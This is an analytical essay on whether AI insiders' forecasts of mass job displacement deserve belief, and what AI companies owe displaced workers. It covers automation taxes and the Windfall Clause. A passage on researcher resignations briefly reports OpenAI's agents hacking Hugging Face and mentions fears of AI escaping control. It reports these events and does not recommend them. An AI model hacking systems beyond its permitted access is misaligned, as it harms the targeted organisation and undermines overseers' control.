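A third person wrote that on days when everything worked, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", because AI did everything better and faster. On days when everything broke, they didn't understand why and realised, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

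Anthropic selected these remarks, so we can't tell how common the feeling is. None of the three employees predicted losing their job. The third employee's bad days give the company a reason to keep the job, since someone has to step in when Claude fails, but also a reason to doubt how well that person can do it. The engineers in August 2025 had already worried about losing the skills to supervise Claude.

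## What do people in the AI industry expect for everyone else, and should they be believed?

Anthropic polled its technical staff about a colleague's job, but many people in the AI industry are gloomier about everyone else's. The journalist Jasmine Sun reports that most people she knows in the industry expect mass displacement within a few years, and Anthropic's chief executive said much the same in public in 2025. He has since changed his emphasis more than once, OpenAI's chief executive has said he was wrong, and Anthropic's own head of economics expects no noticeable effect on unemployment by mid-2027.

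### What researchers say off the record

Sun worked for four years at the newsletter platform Substack, and many of her friends work in AI. In spring 2026 she published an essay in the New York Times about Silicon Valley's fear of a "permanent underclass". The essay took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists, policy experts and policymakers, according to her accompanying post, *notes on AI, labor, and China*. She writes that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed" and have no idea what to do about it.

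Sun's essay grew partly out of a personal project, which she described on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She would spend an hour asking a researcher at a leading AI company, sometimes a friend and sometimes a stranger, about AI's effect on the world. One question was what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea, and many doubted there would be much work left for such a person. Sun calls the expectation of mass displacement in the next few years a "quiet consensus", which includes people who think AI will eventually create more jobs than ever.

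The "permanent underclass" is a more extreme idea. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told Truex that it describes a future in which AI can do everything a person can, better and more cheaply. Workers could no longer earn a living from wages, while people who already owned a lot could rent machines and grow richer, so everyone would be stuck in the class they started in. Sun warned that the phrase is in many ways "a meme and a hyperbole", and that most people who use it don't literally believe it. But most of her contacts do believe that AI will by default increase inequality and make it harder to move up.

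The joke still seems to influence where people work. Sun often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a certain job to escape the permanent underclass. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join AI companies. Such choices are weak evidence of what they believe, because the salaries would attract many of them anyway. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for the podcast in June 2026, lists the motives Sun found among researchers who keep building AI despite their worries. Some are hopeful about what it will do for humanity, some think somebody will build it regardless, and some want to secure their own future.

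Sun says many of these people can't speak publicly because their employers restrict what they may say. Staff at AI companies and investment firms told her they were very worried about the average 22-year-old and wanted her to write about it. One person claimed that several chief executives had said they were replacing staff with AI, starting with contract workers overseas because this would cause less backlash. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but if it is true, American labour statistics would not include these overseas job losses.

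None of this is survey evidence. Sun hasn't published how many of her interviewees worked at AI companies or how many of those held each view, and people who are worried about jobs have more reason to talk to a journalist who writes about them. Having no advice for a 17-year-old is as much a sign of uncertainty as a prediction. Only six of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' interviews raised the loss of employment or human relevance as a concern. Sun's question led people towards jobs, while Field and colleagues' questions led them towards other dangers, so the true share of worried researchers could be anywhere between what the two sets of interviews suggest. But Sun's contacts probably meant what they said, because they had little to gain from exaggerating in private.

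People in China's AI industry seemed to expect displacement too, but with less alarm. On a trip there, Sun met teams from most of the important AI and robotics companies. Researchers talked eagerly about building their own replacements. Employees of Galbot, which runs a pharmacy staffed by a robot, pointed out that the robot needs no training, sleep or breaks. Sun suggests that young Chinese workers already faced fierce competition for jobs before AI, and that many of them earn too little to be worth replacing. She adds that censorship limits what people say about the economy.

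### What the leaders predicted, and when

The best-known forecast came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He mentioned jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting, and accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

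The forecast's two parts, the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, are hard to reconcile. The US has about 160 million jobs and 4% unemployment, so a rise to 10% would put 10 million more people out of work than now, and a rise to 20% would put 27 million more out of work. If the entry-level losses were the only cause, and nobody who lost a job found another, there would have to be 20 million entry-level white-collar jobs for unemployment to reach 10% and 53 million for it to reach 20%. Fifty-three million is a third of all US jobs, which is surely more than the number of entry-level white-collar ones. Unemployment of 20% would therefore require many experienced or manual workers to lose their jobs too, or a deep recession.

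Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years, and that AI more capable than everyone might arrive in one or two years. The new forecast ends in January 2031 instead of May 2030. It is also harder to test, because AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it.

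By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an event at which he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that people burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, the other 10% expands to fill the worker's time, and she becomes about ten times as productive. For this to save every job, customers would have to buy about ten times as much of what these workers make. Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the economy might not adjust smoothly.

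Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Sydney conference by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology when it launched ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by the time he spoke and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", though he said the danger was real and that OpenAI had been right to discuss it (*OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Reuters).

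Altman gave no employment figures. His main evidence was that he had let an AI answer his messages, realised how much people care about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. But human contact protects a job only if customers want it enough to pay for it. People want a reply from Altman because of who he is, while few customers care who reconciled their account. Sun points out that plenty of people, including rich ones, prefer driverless taxis and online doctors' appointments. When her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, Sun stopped going and talked to Claude more instead.

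In the same week as Altman's speech, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. The following month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss whatever anyone did to prevent it. He thought this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) is vaguer still, accepting that AI may unavoidably displace some workers, "though we cannot say how much".

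Both men have since returned to the subject. In October, Altman said that AI would upend jobs but that young people who started businesses could benefit (reported in Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). In November, Amodei warned that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (reported in Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*), which is a much safer prediction than saying it could replace half of them.

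| Date | Who | Forecast | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment at 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs | January 2027 to January 2031 |
| May 2026 | Amodei | The human part of a job can expand | No date |
| May 2026 | Altman | No "jobs apocalypse" | No date |
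| June 2026 | Amodei | "Decent possibility" of lasting job loss | No date |

The earliest date in Amodei's first forecast has passed without the rise in unemployment he predicted, and the rate was 4.0% in November 2026. The statements he and Altman made in May and June 2026 include no deadline or number of lost jobs, so almost any outcome would be consistent with them.

### Why the leaders changed their tone

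Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Amodei's softer language in May. New evidence may have changed his mind, or he may have found that talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. In *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) thinks several pressures acted on technology executives at once. By its account, companies preparing to sell shares to the public needed a good story, public anger about AI was growing, the jobs data showed no catastrophe, and AI had proved more expensive and less impressive in practice than its makers had promised.

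OpenAI had a lot at stake when Altman spoke in Sydney. It was about to file confidentially for a stock market listing that could value the company at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion.

Sun takes the retreat as a sign that Amodei and Altman meant their earlier warnings. If the warnings had been marketing, she argues, the leaders would have had no reason to drop them just when they needed investors to like them. Her conclusion also matches what she heard in private.

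Her argument is only partly convincing, because a company can have different audiences at different times. A prediction that AI would soon replace half of all junior office workers might have impressed private investors, corporate customers and ambitious recruits in 2025, but frightened voters and buyers of newly listed shares in 2026. A company interested only in profit could therefore have made the warning and then withdrawn it. Amodei's essay of June 2026 is better evidence that he is sincere, because he again warned of lasting job loss when the incentive to be reassuring was, if anything, stronger.

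Amodei has also made proposals that would cost his company money. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He said this wasn't in his economic interest. Suggesting the tax costs him much less than paying it would, but he probably wouldn't have brought it up if he only wanted to advertise his product.

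So the leaders and their staff probably believe most of what they say about jobs, though, as Sun points out, they may still be wrong.

### What economists expect

According to Sun's essay, most economists and AI experts don't expect an outcome as extreme as a permanent underclass. Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei as Anthropic's head of economics, is one of the more cautious economists. In July 2026, he wrote that he didn't expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment a year later. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his reasons, which are that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET, that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes, and that people who know their field well get better results from it.

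McCrory and Amodei could both turn out to be right, although Lichtenberg presents McCrory's forecast as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory's forecast covers one year, while Amodei's covers up to five. McCrory also relies on the finding that unemployment hasn't risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. This is evidence against mass layoffs, but it is weaker evidence about the entry-level jobs in Amodei's forecast, because the unemployment figures leave out people looking for a first job.

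In September, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI has about as much effect as the internet in the mildest scenario, and as much as the internet and electricity arriving together in the middle one. The most extreme scenario has no historical precedent, and the fastest growth comes with the greatest disruption to white-collar work. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its one-in-five figure from these scenarios. The economists weren't predicting that figure, which results from the model's assumptions.

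Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* reports that when the model uses the typical survey respondent's expectations, the economy is about 10% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is around 5%. About one respondent in ten gave answers that match the extreme scenario. The respondents weren't a panel of economists, so the 5% is a figure the model calculated from their beliefs, not a professional forecast.

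| Forecast | Date | US unemployment | Extra people unemployed, compared with November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCrory | July 2027 | Not noticeably higher because of AI | Few or none |
| Typical survey respondent | 2030 | About 5% | 1.7 million |
| Amodei, lower figure | By May 2030 | 10% | 10 million |
| Amodei, upper figure | By May 2030 | 20% | 27 million |

Even Amodei's lower figure implies six times as many extra unemployed people as the typical respondent's answers do. The Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers amounts to about 14 million people, which is between Amodei's two figures. But it includes everyone who would lose a job, and many of them would presumably find another, so unemployment would rise by less than that.

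Job losses that have only a small effect on national unemployment can still do great harm. Sun quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who says that for workers "the short run can be a lifetime". She compares the risk to the "China shock", in which American factory towns lost jobs to Chinese imports. The loss of a few million jobs caused immense suffering, even where hospitals and other employers created new ones, because not everyone could or would retrain and much of the new work paid badly.

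Amodei and more optimistic economists disagree largely about whether AI will leave other work for people to do. In the past, when machines took over some tasks, workers could switch to tasks that machines couldn't do. Amodei thinks AI may learn the new tasks faster than people can. Sun gives the example of programming. Claude Code does better work than junior engineers but not senior ones, so demand for senior engineers is rising. If coding agents keep improving at the current rate, companies may not need senior engineers in two years either, however much software they sell. Under the Jevons paradox, demand for software would grow, but that would create demand for engineers only while some of the work still requires them.

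### Good judges of AI, poor judges of employers

Insiders have a clear advantage over economists because they use new models before anyone else and see how quickly each one improves on the last. Their record of predicting capabilities is also good. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, as many insiders had predicted when it could barely write a program. When informed forecasters have been wrong about AI's abilities, they have often expected too little, as they did when forecasting the length of software tasks that models could complete by the end of 2026.

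Their predictions of when AI would have its effects have been less reliable. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that AI able to work as a mid-level engineer would probably arrive that year. But in August 2025, more than half of the staff Anthropic surveyed could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Altman has said that OpenAI was right about the technology and wrong about its effects on society, which fits the wider record well.

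An invented example shows why someone can know a lot about AI and still forecast jobs poorly. Suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to do most entry-level office tasks by 2030. If it can, she sees a 50% chance that most employers will reorganise their work around it by then. If they do, she sees a 40% chance that entry-level employment will halve, instead of juniors moving on to other tasks. She should then put the chance of a halving at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%.

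If she then learns from an unreleased model that AI will definitely be capable enough, her forecast rises only to 20%. If she is instead too pessimistic about employers and puts the second and third chances at 80% and 70%, her forecast rises to about 50%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two steps she has no special knowledge about.

Sun thinks most people in the industry overestimate how easy other jobs will be to automate, because software is the only work many of them have ever done. Programmers share a vast amount of code publicly, which companies can use to train models. Most of what an engineer needs to know is in the codebase, the work happens entirely on a computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. None of this is true of a social worker's job. AI's better results in coding than in freelance work suggest that Sun is right about the present, though AI has also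 progressed quickly outside coding.

AI companies also don't decide how employers use their products. Altman has argued for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, but Sun doubts that OpenAI can restrict its customers to helpful uses. An image generator may help a senior designer try out ideas for a new brand and also replace the junior who drew pictures for her firm's blog. A growing start-up may use Claude Code to build more features and keep hiring, while a software firm in decline may use it to cut half of its engineers. A researcher would need to know about the firms' customers and finances to predict which will happen more often.

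Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. They live in the same city, read the same posts and discuss the same forecasts at parties, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In a simple statistical model, the average of n people's guesses is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent guesses, where r is the correlation between the people's errors. Fifty people's guesses are then equivalent to about two independent ones if r is 0.5, and to between eight and nine if r is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be low.

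Sun gives an example of how their shared outlook can mislead them. Many researchers she knows in San Francisco look forward to a life of leisure paid for by a guaranteed income, but she says the idea is very unpopular with the American public because most people want to work. Researchers who misjudge what people want may also misjudge how hard workers, voters and customers will resist automation.

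Predictions of job loss could also help cause it. In 2025, Axios reported that its own managers had to explain why AI wouldn't soon be doing a job before it would approve a new hire, and that many chief executives were having similar discussions. If employers stop hiring juniors because they trust forecasts from AI companies, young people will lose opportunities even if the forecasts are wrong about what AI can do. In the experiment with German tax advisers, those who read that computers could do most of their clerks' work didn't change their hiring plans, which is somewhat reassuring. But they read a table from a research institute, and a chief executive may find Amodei more persuasive.

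A forecast of job loss can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Amodei says he speaks out so that governments and companies have time to adapt, and if they succeeded, his forecast would look like a mistake. This can't explain why unemployment has stayed low so far, because governments have done very little about AI and jobs.

AI companies' staff deserve more trust than almost anyone else when they predict what models will be able to do in the next year or two. Their predictions about unemployment deserve much less, and a labour economist who took their view of AI's abilities seriously would probably make better ones. She would treat the "quiet consensus" as a good reason to consider large job losses possible within ten years, but a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs or when.

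### Job loss is not the fear behind the resignations

In September 2026, NPR reported on another kind of worry among AI researchers. Some thought companies were racing to build powerful AI while safety measures fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). Public attention had followed the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could cause human extinction, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

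Fear of catastrophe and fear of job loss both depend on AI becoming much more capable, but they concern different events. AI could displace millions of bookkeepers by working reliably and cheaply, as its makers intended. Researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly worry that AI will escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A model that often disobeyed instructions would be more dangerous than an obedient one, but employers would be less willing to replace staff with it.

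Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or the automation of AI research. He proposes to deal with job loss through economic policy instead, so a model that was safe in these four ways could go on sale even if it threatened millions of jobs.

Sun says it isn't unusual for a researcher at an AI company to expect mass job displacement and also to see around a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. A few influential people she met seemed not to care whether humans stay in charge. One was more worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be running things after AI had surpassed them.

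A resignation over safety is therefore poor evidence of what someone expects to happen to jobs. A person may leave because she thinks there is a small chance that AI will cause extinction, but expect most people to stay employed if humanity survives. And many of the researchers who told Sun they had no advice for a 17-year-old are still working on the next model.

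## What do AI companies owe people whose work their products replace?

A company doesn't normally owe anything to workers at other firms who lose their jobs because its product is better or cheaper. The case for treating AI companies differently depends on what they foresee, and it can be set out in five steps:

1. An AI company expects its products to end many people's jobs.
2. Those people did not agree to this and cannot insure themselves against it.
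3. The company profits from the products and could reduce the harm.
4. Anyone who foresees serious harm and contributes to it must warn the people affected, reduce the harm or compensate them.
5. The company must therefore warn, reduce the harm or compensate.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks because, with the word "or", a company could satisfy it just by publishing an honest warning. To show that a company owes more, we would need to show that a warning isn't enough for the people who would lose their jobs.

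### What a company can foresee

Staff beliefs matter most to the first step. If researchers privately expect mass displacement and the chief executive warns of it in public, the company can't later claim that the losses were unforeseeable. These expectations don't show that the losses will happen, since insiders are better at judging what models can do than how employers will use them. But a company that thinks its products might cause mass job losses has to take precautions to protect workers, even if the losses probably won't happen.

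The first step is also too strong, because a company has no single expectation. Anthropic's chief executive and its head of economics emphasise quite different outcomes. A more defensible claim is that the company has good reason to see a serious chance of large job losses. That claim could be true even if most of its staff turn out to be wrong.

A company's duties should depend on what it could reasonably find out about job loss, rather than on what its staff are recorded as believing. Otherwise, it could reduce its duties by no longer asking them. Under this standard, a company that avoids the question has the same duties as one that runs surveys, but less information to help it meet them.

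### Consent and insurance

The fact that workers didn't consent to being replaced does little by itself to show that AI companies owe them something. Most people think someone can open a café without permission from the café across the road. Consent matters more when people have no other way to protect themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a comment that clerical and customer support workers are highly vulnerable because they have little bargaining power and AI could take over their tasks quickly.

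Private insurance against displacement by AI would be hard for insurers to offer. Suppose five million people each face a 10% chance of losing $50,000. If the risks are independent, like most house fires, an insurer can expect to pay out close to $25 billion, and can cover this by charging each customer a little over $5,000. If the risks all depend on whether AI becomes good enough, the insurer has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of owing $250 billion, which would bankrupt it. People who know that their jobs are in danger would also be the most eager to buy.

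Many countries pay unemployment benefits, though usually for a limited time and at less than full pay. Workers could also protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies, which might rise in value if AI took their jobs. But this works only for people with savings, and a clerk who bought $2,000 of shares would need them to rise to 26 times their purchase price to make up for a $50,000 loss.

### Would another company do it anyway?

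AI companies can argue that withholding a product would save no jobs, because a competitor would sell the same one. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar competitive pressure among firms that use AI. In the model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then spends less, but most of the sales lost as a result are at other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group, even if it can foresee the outcome exactly.

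Each firm chooses the share of tasks it automates, α, so that the last task is just worth automating:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending the whole industry loses per task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. If the firms could decide jointly, they would choose (s − ℓ) / k. In the researchers' illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. So s is 70% of the wage and ℓ is 35%. The table adds the assumption that k equals the wage.

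| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Tasks automated if firms acted as one | Tax per task that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | none |
| 2 | 53% | 35% | 18% of the wage |
| 5 | 63% | 35% | 28% of the wage |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35% of the wage |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation works. In their model, a voluntary pact fails because each firm earns more by breaking it, whatever the others do. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their firms help but aren't enough. A universal basic income raises living standards but doesn't change the incentive to automate.

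The model is deliberately simple. Its basic version assumes that firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, although the researchers report that the problem remains when they relax this assumption. The model also describes firms that buy AI, not firms that develop it. Developers face similar competition, but few are at the frontier. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, a company that holds back a model could delay displacement by up to six months.

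The objection is therefore fairly strong against asking one company to hold back for long, but weak against asking it to compensate the people whose work its products replace. A factory that poisons a river still has to pay for the damage, even if another factory would have taken the same site. If only a rule that binds every company would work, a company that relies on this objection has good reason to support one.

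### Competition has always cost people their jobs

Step four seems to apply too widely. The makers of email could foresee that people would post fewer letters, but few people think those makers owed postal workers compensation. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the view that no compensation is owed in such cases. He argued that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society allows this because everyone is better off when people can pursue their aims without worrying about it. In his view, the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

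But someone who fails an examination can usually take another one. A displaced translator could also compete again if there were other work she could do as well as AI can. If AI took over most of that work too, she would lose that chance and have much less reason to accept the rules. Mill's defence therefore gets weaker as AI displaces more people, so a company that forecasts very large job losses can't comfortably rely on it.

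Even Mill's permissive rule does not allow fraud, so a company would break it by telling investors that its models would replace office workers while telling those workers they had nothing to fear.

Consumers' gains are a better argument for using AI than for leaving displaced workers without help, because gains large enough to excuse the harm are also large enough to pay for compensation. Suppose a claims clerk earns $50,000 a year and AI can do her work for $5,000. Her employer and its customers together gain $45,000 a year. If she is out of work for a year, they could replace all her lost pay and come out ahead in the second year. If AI costs $48,000 instead, they gain only $2,000 a year and would need 25 years to cover the same loss. Economists call this "so-so" automation because it displaces workers without raising productivity much.

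### Are employers or governments responsible instead?

The claims clerk's case also shows why an AI company can't owe full compensation alone. The company receives at most $5,000 a year for the work and spends much of that on computing, while the clerk loses $50,000. Most of the gain goes to her employer and its customers.

Some anonymous experts quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* go further and place none of the responsibility on AI companies. One argues that makers of chatbots shouldn't be responsible for protecting call centre workers, because the call centres decide whether to dismiss or retrain them. The expert compares this to mining, where the responsibility lies with mine owners, unions and governments.

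The employer makes the decision, but the law may require little of it. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that replacing someone with an AI tool doesn't in itself make a dismissal unfair, provided the selection for redundancy is fair. It cites an Irish case about a TikTok employee whose monitoring role was due to go to an AI tool. If directors serve shareholders alone, they owe such employees only what law and contracts require, but if a company must also consider others with a stake in it, they should at least consult staff openly about plans for AI. Neither view clearly covers what the AI company owes the claims clerk, since it has never employed her.

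Governments are the natural choice to make large payments because they can tax everyone who gains, including employers and consumers. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill also argued that governments must relieve the harm machines do to workers in the short run, even though machines benefit workers in the long run. He thought nothing deserved lawmakers' attention more than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

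A company still has duties that a government can't carry out for it. Only the company knows what its unreleased models can do. It also sells abroad, so an American model may displace a call centre worker in Manila who can't claim American benefits or vote in American elections. And a company that says governments should pay for the transition can't consistently lobby against the taxes that would fund it.

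### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

A company can have a duty to prepare for a large harm even if the probability is low and the company's forecast may well be wrong. In the earlier example, five million people each face a 10% chance of losing $50,000, so their expected loss is 0.1 × 5,000,000 × $50,000, or $25 billion.

Suppose a retraining and job placement programme costs $1 billion to set up now and would prevent a tenth of the losses if they happened.

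| Chance of the job losses | Expected loss | Expected saving from the programme | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| 4% | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $125 billion | $12.5 billion | $11.5 billion |

Spending the money would be right if the losses had a 10% chance of happening, even though it would be wasted nine times out of ten. Spending this much would be wrong at a 1% chance, so there isn't a duty to prepare for every imaginable disaster. Critics of the companies' forecasts therefore need to argue that the chance is below about 4%, not just that the losses are unlikely.

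The programme's effectiveness matters as much as the probability. If it prevented just 1% of the losses, it would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40%. A company that supplied a fifth of the AI might reasonably owe a fifth of the programme's cost, or $200 million.

### Warning people, sharing data and slowing down

Honest warning is the least burdensome duty AI companies could have to these workers, and the hardest to reject. Mill thought that someone about to cross an unsafe bridge should normally hear of the danger and then decide for himself. He also thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, since no buyer would want to be unaware of the danger. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the buyer of an AI model is usually the employer, while the job at risk is the employee's.

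A useful warning has to be specific. "AI may displace some workers" gives a bookkeeper no reason to do anything differently. She could act if an AI company said, for example, that it sees a 30% chance of its models doing most bookkeeping within three years, and explained why. False alarms also do harm, since students may abandon careers that would have lasted. The company should therefore publish its probabilities and later report how accurate they were.

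Even workers who get perfect warning that AI will take their jobs have to pay for their own move to other work. A 25-year-old can retrain, but a 58-year-old may not have the time or savings to do so.

A company can easily share data that helps governments direct their support. Usage records can show that customers have begun to hand whole tasks in an occupation to AI before layoffs appear in labour statistics. The company would have to protect customers' privacy and some commercial secrets, which it could largely do by publishing only totals by occupation.

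Slowing down can help a great deal, because more of the job cuts can then come from people retiring or moving on. Suppose an occupation has a million workers, 40,000 of whom leave each year, and AI eliminates 300,000 of the jobs. If this takes eight years, employers need not dismiss anyone, but if it takes two, they have to dismiss about 220,000 people. Mill was optimistic about machines partly because he thought firms always introduced them gradually. He wanted lawmakers to slow them down if they ever spread fast enough to seriously reduce the funds available to pay workers.

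Delay would also make patients and customers wait longer for whatever the model does well, and competitors might fill the gap. A law could keep competitors from doing so, but people would still have to wait. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Beraja and Zorzi's finding that automation can be inefficient when displaced workers can't borrow enough to get by while they look for new work. That strengthens the case for slowing down, but it may be cheaper to lend or give those workers money.

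AI companies also have some duty to design products that help workers instead of replacing them, such as a tool that checks a translator's draft rather than one that translates unaided. This duty is limited because customers can often use the same model for either purpose.

### Paying for new jobs

Philosophers disagree with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas about whether a tax on automation is the right response. In *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, Parr (2022) argues that we can embrace automation as long as we create new job opportunities to compensate the people whose livelihoods it destroys.

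One way to decide what form this help should take is to ask what insurance people would have bought if they all had the same amount of money and didn't know their own risk. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed this test for other kinds of bad luck. Most people would presumably want cover for lost income, but many would also pay for help finding another job, because work gives them more than money. Fewer would pay to stop automation altogether, because that would also mean giving up cheaper goods and easier work.

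The disagreement depends partly on how well new jobs replace old ones. If displaced workers soon earn as much as before, ℓ in the formula is close to zero and firms have little reason to automate too much. But if AI learns new tasks faster than people do, as Amodei fears, retraining could prepare them for jobs that are about to disappear.

### The Windfall Clause

A company that doubts its own forecast can promise to pay only if it becomes enormously profitable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. One motive was to help people who lose their jobs to automation. The donated share would rise in steps, like an income tax, as the company's profit grew relative to the world economy.

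| Part of the company's profit, as a share of the world economy | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

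The promise looks cheap in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues put its cost at $649 million in 2019, assuming that the company had a 1% chance of such profits and would then pay the same amount every year forever. They discounted future payments at about 10% a year; a rate of exactly 10% gives about $1 billion. They compare their estimate with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They also argue that American company law should allow the promise, because courts judge such a decision by its expected cost when the company makes it.

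They accept that taxes might be better, but a company can commit to sharing profits without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that AI models draw on centuries of human work in their training data, which is another reason to share profits. This reason would hold even if nobody lost a job, but it doesn't favour displaced workers in particular. A novelist whose books trained a model may have a claim on these grounds that a driver who loses his job to AI does not.

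Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher points out that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Whoever drafts it today might have $10 million to spend. Leike looked for court cases in which one side had outspent the other a million to one and found nothing close. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in the 1990s, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one, and the campaigners still won on some points.

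A reader replied that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, which seems right, because even a huge legal budget won't change a clear contract. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* raises another concern, that the law may offer no satisfactory remedy if a company breaks its promise. Naming one recipient in advance would help a little, because that organisation would have a strong motive to sue.

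Another criticism is that the clause could make company leaders too powerful. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers a chief executive who owns 10% of a company. Without the clause, she receives 10% of its profits. If the clause takes half, she receives 5% but may also decide how to spend the donated 50%. Someone with strong political views might prefer that and race harder to get it. The original proposal included ways to pay the money to a trust outside the company's control. That would answer much of this objection, as would agreeing on the beneficiaries now.

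Companies also need a reason to sign a windfall clause, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, stress that each company must believe the others will keep their promises. Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* suggests paying in shares instead of cash, so that a company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits.

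For displaced workers, the high threshold may be the biggest problem. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on annual profits of up to $120 billion. On a profit of $500 billion it would owe $3.8 billion, or $760 each for five million displaced workers. AI could also eliminate millions of jobs without producing a windfall, if competition between AI companies kept prices low and passed the gains to employers and consumers. The clause suits a world in which one company becomes extraordinarily rich. The Future of Humanity Institute, where the proposal originated, presented it as only one of many possible solutions.

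### What money can replace

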